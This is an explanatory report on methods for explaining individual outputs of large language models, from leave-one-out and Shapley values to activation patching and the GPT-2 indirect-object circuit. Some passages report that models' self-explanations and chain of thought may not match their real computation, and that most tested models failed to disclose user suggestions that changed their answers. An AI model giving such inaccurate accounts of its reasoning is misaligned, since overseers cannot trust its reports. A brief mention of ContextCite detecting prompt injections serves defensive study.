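# Attribution and circuit tracing: explaining individual outputs of large language models

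## How a language model produces an answer, and what explaining one answer means

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates how likely each piece of text in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers design the training process, but training sets the network's billions of numbers, and nobody writes down the procedure by which those numbers turn a question into an answer. Attribution and circuit tracing are methods for recovering part of that procedure afterwards. Attribution scores the words of a prompt, or parts inside the model, by how much each contributed to one output. Circuit tracing also follows the connections between the parts, from the prompt to the output.

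### From prompt to next token

The example here is a short prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, uses this prompt with a small 18-layer research model, which continued it with "basketball" at 65% confidence. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies the same tracing method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time.

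Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words: "Fact", a colon, "Michael", "Jordan" and so on. Each token has an entry in a large table, and the entry is a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer of the model reads the stream and adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update as two additions, which together come to

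$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attn}^{l} + \text{mlp}^{l}$$

where $x^{l}$ is the stream on its way into layer $l$, and the other two terms are the outputs of that layer's attention heads and of its MLP.

An attention head moves information between positions. For position $i$ it computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to and including $i$, based on how well a "query" vector at $i$ matches a "key" vector at $j$. The weights sum to one. The head then adds this to the stream at $i$:

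$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

The query and key calculations determine where the information comes from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head copies. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function to get the activation of one neuron, and multiplies the activations by a second matrix. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

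*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, studied what these parts do with an athlete's name. It used prompts of this kind about 1,500 players of baseball, basketball and American football in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. Layers 0 and 1 combine the parts of the name at its last token, "Jordan". The MLPs of layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple calculation can recover the sport. Attention heads in later layers, notably head 20 of layer 16, then copy the sport from the "Jordan" position to the end of the prompt.

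At that last position, the model computes the dot product of the finished stream with a separate vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each result is that token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. Software uses those probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again for the next one.

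Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is a sum and, leaving aside a normalisation step, each logit is a sum of contributions from individual heads and MLPs. Much of attribution relies on this fact, but a list of direct contributions would miss some components that affect the answer. In Pythia, for example, the MLPs that retrieve the sport do so at the "Jordan" position and affect the logits at the end of the prompt only through later heads.

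### Choosing what to explain

A reply of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs of the model, and each run after the first includes the tokens generated so far in its input. No single number represents the whole answer, so researchers usually pick one position, ideally where the reply becomes committed to a particular answer, and explain the logit of one token there. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how their model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", they explained the logit of the single token "DAG".

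Even one logit is an awkward target, because logits only matter relative to each other. If every logit rises by three, no probability changes. For this reason many studies explain the difference between two logits, which has a plain meaning:

$$\text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B) = \log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

A logit difference of 2 makes token A about 7.4 times as probable as token B. Google DeepMind's researchers used this measure to compare the athlete's own sport with another athlete's sport, and checked how the difference changed when they altered one component.

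The choice of comparison changes the explanation. In the Anthropic model, Ameisen and colleagues traced two main paths to "basketball". One starts from "plays" and "sport" and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from the name and raises basketball while lowering football. An explanation of the basketball logit alone has to include both paths, but an explanation of the basketball logit minus the football logit should mostly leave out the first, since it raises both logits. Without a worked example before the question, Pythia puts a good deal of probability on "his" or "her" as the next word, so a researcher could also compare "basketball" with "his" to ask why the model names a sport at all.

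### Words, components and training data

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) separate three questions about an output: which parts of the input, which components inside the model, and which training examples mattered. They argue that researchers answer all three with much the same techniques. Researchers can remove something and see what changes, compute a gradient (the rate at which the output responds to a small change), or fit a simple linear model to the results of many such changes.

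Attributing an output to training examples means working out how it would differ if the model had never seen some of them. Retraining the model without each example would take far too much computation, so most methods estimate the effect instead. This is a separate field, with commercial products that link an answer to training data.

The rest of this report covers explanations based on prompt words and on internal components, which give different kinds of answer. Scoring each word of the example might show that "Jordan" and "sport" mattered most. That is useful but unsurprising, and it doesn't show whether the model retrieved a fact about the man or relied on a looser association between the name and the game. Finding that out requires looking at the components.

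### One answer, a class of answers, and the model's own account

Explaining why a model wrote "basketball" after one prompt is a different task from explaining how it recalls sports. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) associates each task with a separate strand of research. Local attribution methods developed to explain why a model made a particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks, developed to explain how a model solves a general class of problems.

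An explanation of how a model generally does a task can be a bad explanation of one particular answer. Google DeepMind's researchers replaced Pythia's computation from layer 16 onwards with a single linear calculation on the stream at the "Jordan" position, and still got the right sport for 98% of athletes. When they also simplified the earlier layers and stopped the lookup at layer 6, they got 85%. This simplified version is a respectable account of how Pythia recalls sports, but it names the wrong sport for roughly one in seven athletes. The full model names the right sport for every athlete in the set, so the simplified version leaves out whatever produced the full model's answers about those players. Sharkey and colleagues say that circuits found for a whole task commonly approximate the average case well but individual inputs poorly.

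A trace of one prompt covers only what was active on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read connections directly from the weights to cover all prompts at once, but they found strong connections between units that never activate together on real text. Those connections have no influence on what the model does, so reading the weights alone can also mislead.

A traced cause also differs from the explanation a model generates when a user asks for one. If the user asks "Why did you say basketball?", the model runs again on a longer prompt and produces tokens that are probable in that context. The reply might be that Jordan played for the Chicago Bulls. That fact supports the answer, but it may not describe the computation that produced the word "basketball". The same doubt applies to chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Self-reports may still carry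 some information. Anthropic's interpretability research site, *Transformer Circuits Thread*, lists a paper from October 2025 with evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. But checking whether a particular report is accurate requires measuring those states independently of the text the model generates.

### Features, neurons and superposition

Component attribution needs components small enough to interpret. A whole MLP takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Individual neurons are smaller, but many appear to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

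For this reason researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction or unit inside the model that is active for one recognisable concept, such as basketball. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to give, and they work with several. (In research on input attribution the word has an older sense, and means a part of the input.)

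The paper by Elhage and colleagues is the standard source for superposition, the leading explanation of polysemantic neurons. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves many neurons. Some researchers now dispute this explanation, including Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. To show that superposition can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, and every feature always active, the network kept the two most important features and dropped the other three. When the features were only rarely active, it began to store extra ones.

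The arithmetic shows why rarity matters. Suppose each feature $j$ has a strength $x_j$ and a direction $W_j$. The network stores the sum of all the $x_j W_j$, and recovers feature $i$ as

$$\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The term with $j = i$ is the feature itself. All the others are interference, and they appear because more than two directions can't be mutually perpendicular in a plane. If most features are inactive most of the time, most of those terms are zero, and a slightly negative $b_i$ pushes the small remainder below zero, where ReLU removes it. Spaces with thousands of dimensions are much roomier than a plane, and hold a vast number of directions that are almost perpendicular.

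If a language model stores concepts like this, a high score for a single neuron explains little. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained an additional network to extract features, and traced the "basketball" answer through those. These features don't always match a single concept either. The group they labelled "Michael Jordan" includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

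### Finding information and showing that the model used it

Ablation means replacing a component's contribution with zero, an average or some other value, and running the model to see what changes. Google DeepMind's researchers replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 upwards with its average while Pythia processed the name. They could still recover the sport almost as accurately as before, and concluded that those layers matter little for looking it up. In the Anthropic model, ablating either the "Michael Jordan" features or the "sport" features affected the basketball logit strongly and the other group of features less, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

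Steering changes an activation along a chosen direction to change the output. Researchers can add a vector to the residual stream or multiply a feature's activation. In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied the activations of each word's features by minus one. A successful steering experiment shows that later layers respond to the direction. It is weaker evidence about how the model produced the original answer, because a large enough change may have effects that the feature never had at its natural strength.

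A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations without changing the model. A probe on the stream at "Jordan" recovers the athlete's sport with good accuracy by layer 6. This doesn't show that the model answers "basketball" because of the information the probe found, since activations hold a great deal of information that plays no part in the answer. When Google DeepMind's researchers gave Pythia an athlete's name with no question, they could still read the sport from the activations with only a small loss of accuracy. "Basketball" would also be present at Jordan's name if the prompt went on to ask for his birthplace, because later words can't alter the stream at earlier positions. Because activations have so many dimensions, a probe can also succeed by picking up something merely correlated with the property, which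 no later layer uses. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

In Pythia, the researchers had this further evidence, because the model's output changed when they overwrote the part of the activation that the probe reads. The probe behind the 98% figure also involved no training. They built it by combining the matrices that head 20 of layer 16 uses to copy information with the vectors that the model uses to compute the logits for the three sports. Its accuracy therefore shows what can be read from the activations with weights that the model itself applies to them, rather than what a classifier can learn to read.

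## Which words of the prompt mattered

Input attribution scores each part of a prompt by how much it contributed to one output. The parts can be tokens, sentences or whole documents. The researcher chooses a number $f(x)$ to explain, where $x$ is the prompt. For a single output token, this is usually its logit or a logit difference. For a longer statement, it is usually the statement's log-probability, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

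"Contributed" here means caused. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from ordinary citation, in which a source supports a statement. If a model misreads a line in a news article and writes something false, nothing in the article supports the statement, but the misread line caused it, so a causal score should pick that line out.

### Leaving words out

The most direct method is leave-one-out. The researcher removes part $i$, runs the model on what remains, and takes the difference:

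$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

A prompt with $n$ parts needs $n$ extra runs, which is a lot for a long document scored token by token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, proved that a randomised algorithm can sometimes use far fewer. It estimates all $n$ scores to within an error of order $\varepsilon$, with a number of model calls proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the proof assumes that $f$ changes smoothly as parts are gradually removed from the prompt, meaning that the higher-order terms of its Taylor expansion shrink fast enough.

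Removing a word can also break the sentence. Deleting "sport" from the basketball prompt leaves "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the of", so any fall in the basketball logit combines the effect of losing the word with the effect of the broken sentence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithful attribution. The scores must predict the effect of intervening on the prompt, and the model must have been trained on prompts altered in the same way. Ordinary chat models aren't deliberately trained on sentences with missing words, so word-by-word deletion probably fails the second condition. Removing whole sentences or passages causes less disruption of this kind.

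### When two passages contain the same fact

Suppose a user supplies two passages, A and B, along with a question. Let $v$ be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose it can't answer without help. If each passage contains the needed fact, leaving out either one doesn't change $v$, because the fact is still in the other. Both passages therefore score 0, as an irrelevant passage would.

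Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper in game theory, avoid this by testing each part in every possible combination with the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ parts, and $S$ runs over all the subsets that don't include part $i$. If we start with no parts and add them one at a time, the Shapley value of part $i$ is how much $v$ rises when part $i$ is added, averaged over all possible orders.

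Two passages can be added in only two orders. In each order, the first passage raises $v$ from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each passage's average contribution is one half.

Suppose the model needs both passages, because A names the company a person runs and B gives the year that company was founded. Removing either passage breaks the answer, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1. For the Shapley value, the first passage added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each passage's average over the two orders is again one half.

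| | $v$ with neither, A only, B only, both | Leave-one-out for A and B | Shapley value for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both passages are needed | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

So Shapley values can't distinguish redundancy from joint need, although the difference matters to anyone who wants to shorten the prompt. A score for the pair, $v(\text{both}) - v(\text{A}) - v(\text{B}) + v(\text{neither})$, can distinguish them because it is $-1$ for redundancy and $+1$ for joint need. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026), which compares document-search systems, uses a pairwise measure for this purpose alongside Shapley values.

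Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ten passages have 1,024 combinations, and 98 sentences have about $3 \times 10^{29}$. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) applies them to documents retrieved by a search system, which is feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation by changing what $v$ measures, so its scores describe how well each source supports the answer rather than how much it caused the answer. A language model rates how well each source supports each key point of the answer, and only the best source for each point counts, which makes exact Shapley values quick to calculate.

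### Fitting a linear model to many removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues took a cheaper route with their method, also called ContextCite. It splits the context into sources, normally sentences, and makes a few dozen random versions of it, keeping each sentence with probability one half. For each version, the model calculates the probability $p$ of the original statement. ContextCite then fits a linear formula to the results:

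$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure, called lasso, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter to any one statement. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

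The ContextCite paper tested its scores by deleting the top-scoring sentences and measuring how far the log-probability of the statement fell. On two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients and attention weights. It also worked on prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's reply. When an injection succeeded, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

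The linear formula also has the two-passage problem. When fitted directly to $v$ without the lasso penalty, it gives each passage a weight of one half in both rows of the table.

Such redundancy is common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of questions from a benchmark of long PDFs and found that for about one in five, a needed fact also appeared somewhere other than the place the benchmark's annotators had marked. They then gave four models six-page inputs containing such copies, with grey boxes covering either the marked copy or all of them. Of the 32 questions OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly, it still got 30 right with the marked copy covered, but only 17 with every copy covered. Across the four models, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the marked copy was covered but became wrong when every copy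 was. For those answers, removing only the marked copy would have led to the false conclusion that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

Yuan and colleagues also ran ContextCite on one of the models, Qwen3-4B. The marked passage received about a third of the score it would get if the fact appeared only once, and the copies together received roughly the full amount. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and Yuan and colleagues chose inputs that contained copies.

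### Gradients

A gradient is much cheaper, because one forward and one backward pass through the model give a score for every token. The method called gradient times input takes $e_i$, the vector for token $i$, and multiplies it by the gradient of $f$ with respect to that vector:

$$e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} f(x)$$

This is a straight-line estimate of how much $f$ would fall if $e_i$ shrank to zero. (Researchers use the same shortcut for components inside the model.) The estimate can be badly wrong when $f$ isn't a straight line. For example, $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until it reaches 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the score is $2 \times 0 = 0$, even though $f$ would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ went to zero. If $x$ is the number of passages that contain the needed fact, this is the redundancy example again.

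Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the slope along a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is one half and the score is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$. This equals $f(2) - f(0)$, because integrated gradients over all the inputs always sum to the difference between $f$ at the real input and $f$ at the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness, and Shapley values have it too.

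The baseline is a weakness because a language model has no natural "empty" word, and the points on the path between a zero vector and the vector for "Jordan" don't correspond to words.

### Attention weights

Attention weights require no extra computation, since the model already produces them, but they don't reliably show which words mattered. A large weight on position $j$ has little effect on the output if the vector the head copies from there is small, or if nothing later depends on it. Earlier layers may also have moved information from other words into position $j$. In Pythia, for example, a later head that attends to "Jordan" also draws on "Michael", because the early layers have already combined the two.

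Attention heads also differ in what they do. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example from Phi-3.5-mini, using a question about a football player's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to the three distances in the article, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated text. Averaging over all heads gave the top score to an apparently arbitrary token. In the earlier ContextCite tests, averaged attention did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a good result on one model does not guarantee a good result on another.

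Their own method, AT2, keeps the heads separate and learns a coefficient for how much each one should count. It fits these coefficients to the measured effects of random removals, 32 for each of 2,000 training examples. That takes about 64,000 runs, but only once per model. Afterwards, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performs about as well as fitting a new linear formula for every answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini. So attention weights do contain information about influence, but AT2 needed removals to learn which heads' weights contain it.

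In reasoning models, the prompt affects the answer partly through the thoughts the model writes first. To account for this, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) scores how much each generated token depends on each earlier token, then follows those links back to the prompt. In all 40 comparisons on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, this method predicted the effects of altering the prompt better than scoring the answer directly, by 11% on average.

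### What a score can't tell the user

A positive score doesn't reliably show that more of something would raise the output, nor a zero that it makes no difference, though people often read scores this way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for a large family of methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

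The functions $\min(x,1)$, $x/2$ and $\min(2x, 3-x)$ all equal 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must therefore give the input $x=2$ a score of 1 for all three, even though near $x=2$ the first function is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling.

The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear means that when $f$ is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Pick an example, one input, a small interval around that input's value, and two ways the model might behave within the interval, such as rising and falling. Now take any rule that uses only the scores to decide between them. If $p$ is the lowest probability that the rule is right about a model of the first kind, and $q$ is the same for the second kind, then

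$$p + q \le 1$$

and a coin toss already achieves that. The proof works by bending the function outside the interval, which can give the input any score at all without changing what happens inside.

The theorem requires the input to vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. It also requires the baseline to put some weight outside the interval, and the class of possible models to be rich enough to include the bent functions. Moderately large neural networks are rich enough. A passage is either present or absent, so it doesn't meet the first condition, and the theorem doesn't directly cover Shapley values for whole passages. But the two-passage table shows a similar failure for them.

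The result is also about the worst case, so scores from these methods can still be right for a particular model, and for a linear model they always are. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Running the model on altered inputs also works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% probability, whether a fairly smooth model responds to small changes in ten inputs. For someone who wants to know what the answer would be without a passage, the practical advice is to remove the passage and run the model again.

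### Removal tests on current models

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven commercial models on 1,708 factual questions. Each prompt included a hesitant suggestion from the user, sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, and asked the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on. They then removed the suggestion and ran the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four runs without the suggestion.

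Nine of the eleven models named a suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where removing it made a difference. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10% of 126 such cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 17% of 207. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited the suggestion in 23% of the cases where removing it made no difference.

Attribution methods are hard to compare. One common test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, then checks how close the output stays to the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores keeps more words, and can do better for that reason alone. They rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words, and compared gradient, attention and removal methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. No method did best overall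 on this test. Their own combination of gradients and attention did well on a second test, which removed the high-scoring words instead.

Even a perfect score would only identify the words that made a difference. When a prompt states a fact twice, removing each copy in turn can't show which one the model used. When a user's suggestion changes the answer, the model might have treated it as evidence, or might have copied a name that happened to be in the prompt. Removing the suggestion changes the answer in both cases, so the score is the same. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measurements inside the model.

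## Which internal components mattered

Activation patching is the standard way to test what a model component contributes. A researcher copies the component's activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how the output changes. The two prompts differ in one detail, so any effect comes from that detail.

The best-studied example uses GPT-2 small, a model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the correct next word is "John". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt. Finally, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run.

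Let $L$ be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the effect of the patch as the share of the logit difference it restores:

$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $L$ is $+4$ in the clean run, $-4$ in the corrupted run and $+2$ in the patched run, the patch restores $(2+4)/(4+4)$, or 75%. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that a patch can score 50% just by removing the model's preference between the two names, which brings $L$ to 0.

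Patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the prompts. Both prompts here are in English and call for a name, so components that detect these features have nearly the same activations in each run and score about zero. To find the components that detect a repeated name, the researcher needs a corrupted prompt in which no name repeats.

### Restoring a component and damaging it

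The example above restores one component in a corrupted run, which tests whether its clean activation is sufficient to bring back the answer. A researcher can also do the reverse and copy a corrupted activation into a clean run. If the answer breaks, the clean activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that these tests can give very different results. Suppose a component C feeds the output and depends on two earlier components, A and B:

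| | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Damage A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect | The answer breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The answer returns | No effect |

The two-passage problem also arises with components. Each test misses component A in one of the two cases, so *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the tests.

Sufficiency is also weaker than it seems, because a late component's activation already contains the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the neuron normally depends on the head, while restoring only the head has no effect because the corrupted prompt still lacks "Peace".

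### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" in sentences like the one above. Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave "Mary" a higher logit than "John" 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. That percentage compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports about 80% accuracy for the same model on the task.

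Ordinary patching can't show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head, since everything after the patched head responds to the change. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It takes a sender, such as one head, and a receiver, such as the input to a later head, and needs four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its activations.
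2. Do the same on a prompt with three unrelated names.
3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and every other head frozen at its original value. Record what the receiver would now get as input.
4. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that recorded input, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first used the end of the residual stream as the receiver and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that directly raise the logit for "Mary". These "name movers" put 59% of their attention on "Mary" on average, and they copy whatever name they attend to. To find out why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John", Wang and colleagues used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching those four made the name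 movers attend more to "John". Two more rounds of path patching led to heads that detect the repetition of "John".

The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Heads | What they do on this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and pass on its position |
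| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last word, pick up this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little unless a researcher removes the name movers |

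So the model finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it and outputs the other name. The S-inhibition heads mostly pass on where "John" first occurred, and to a lesser extent the name itself. When Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in activations from altered sentences, the logit difference was roughly $2.31p + 0.99t$, where $p$ is $1$ for the correct position and $-1$ for the swapped one, and $t$ is $1$ for the correct name, $0$ for an unrelated one and $-1$ for the swapped one.

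### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the model with every head outside the circuit ablated.

Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same heads are missing from both. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the gap

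$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If the model has two parallel routes to the answer and the circuit includes only one, removing that route stops the circuit but not the model. The gap was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference for "Mary", so the circuit failed this test.

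Minimality requires every head $v$ to matter in at least one setting. There must be some set $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a real difference:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

Every head passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

Choosing a circuit only by its faithfulness, or how closely it matched the full model, would have led to a worse explanation. A simpler circuit with half as many heads differed from the full model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, but removing heads at random showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

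If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

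### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads copied "Mary" in their place, and the negative name movers became less negative. The researchers suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, had caused this.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same kind of compensation during factual recall, where removing one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70% from that work. At that rate, removing a head that raises a logit by 1 would lower the logit by only 0.3.

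Part of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head that contributed strongly can make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this step alone restores a significant part of the lost logit difference.

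Because of self-repair, two reasonable measures of a head's importance can disagree. A head's direct contribution to the logit is measured in the run that produced the answer, while the effect of removing it depends on a second run, in which other components may behave differently. The name movers have a large direct contribution but, as a group, a small removal effect. The direct contribution is the better guide to why the model wrote "Mary", but it misses heads that affect the output only through other heads.

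### What to put in place of an activation

Li and Janson note in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (2024) that researchers have not agreed on what value should replace an ablated activation. Using zero is simple, but later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, so zeroing it can do unrelated damage. Wang and colleagues found the results of zeroing noisy and used averages instead.

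An average keeps whatever all the averaged prompts have in common. In every sentence of the indirect-object task, one name occurs twice, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that Wang and colleagues wanted to remove. They instead averaged over sentences with three different names.

Another option is to corrupt the prompt by swapping a word or adding random noise to the word's vector. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. With noise, the effect of the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16. Researchers in an influential earlier study had taken this peak as a sign of where the model stores facts. With swapped words, the peak was only a fifth to half as high and hardly stood out.

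On the indirect-object task, adding noise made one of the duplicate-token heads seem harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that head helpful. Zhang and Nanda traced this to the noise, which largely stopped the head from attending to the earlier "John". They recommend swapping words instead, because the model then processes an ordinary sentence.

### Searching automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. It starts at the output and patches each incoming connection with its corrupted value, one at a time. If the output barely changes, ACDC drops the connection. It then repeats the process for the components that feed the remaining connections, working back to the input.

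Each test needs a run of the model, which becomes impractical for small components because there are so many of them. A 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all the effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass. For a component with activation $a$, the estimate is

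$$(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Attribution patching works like gradient times input, but multiplies the gradient by the change in the activation instead of by the input. Nanda calculates that it is about 30,000 times faster than real patching when testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Nanda recommends using it to make a shortlist of components, then checking those with real patches.

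The estimate fails when $L$ isn't linear between the two activations. In Nanda's tests, it worked well for individual heads but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch makes a large change.

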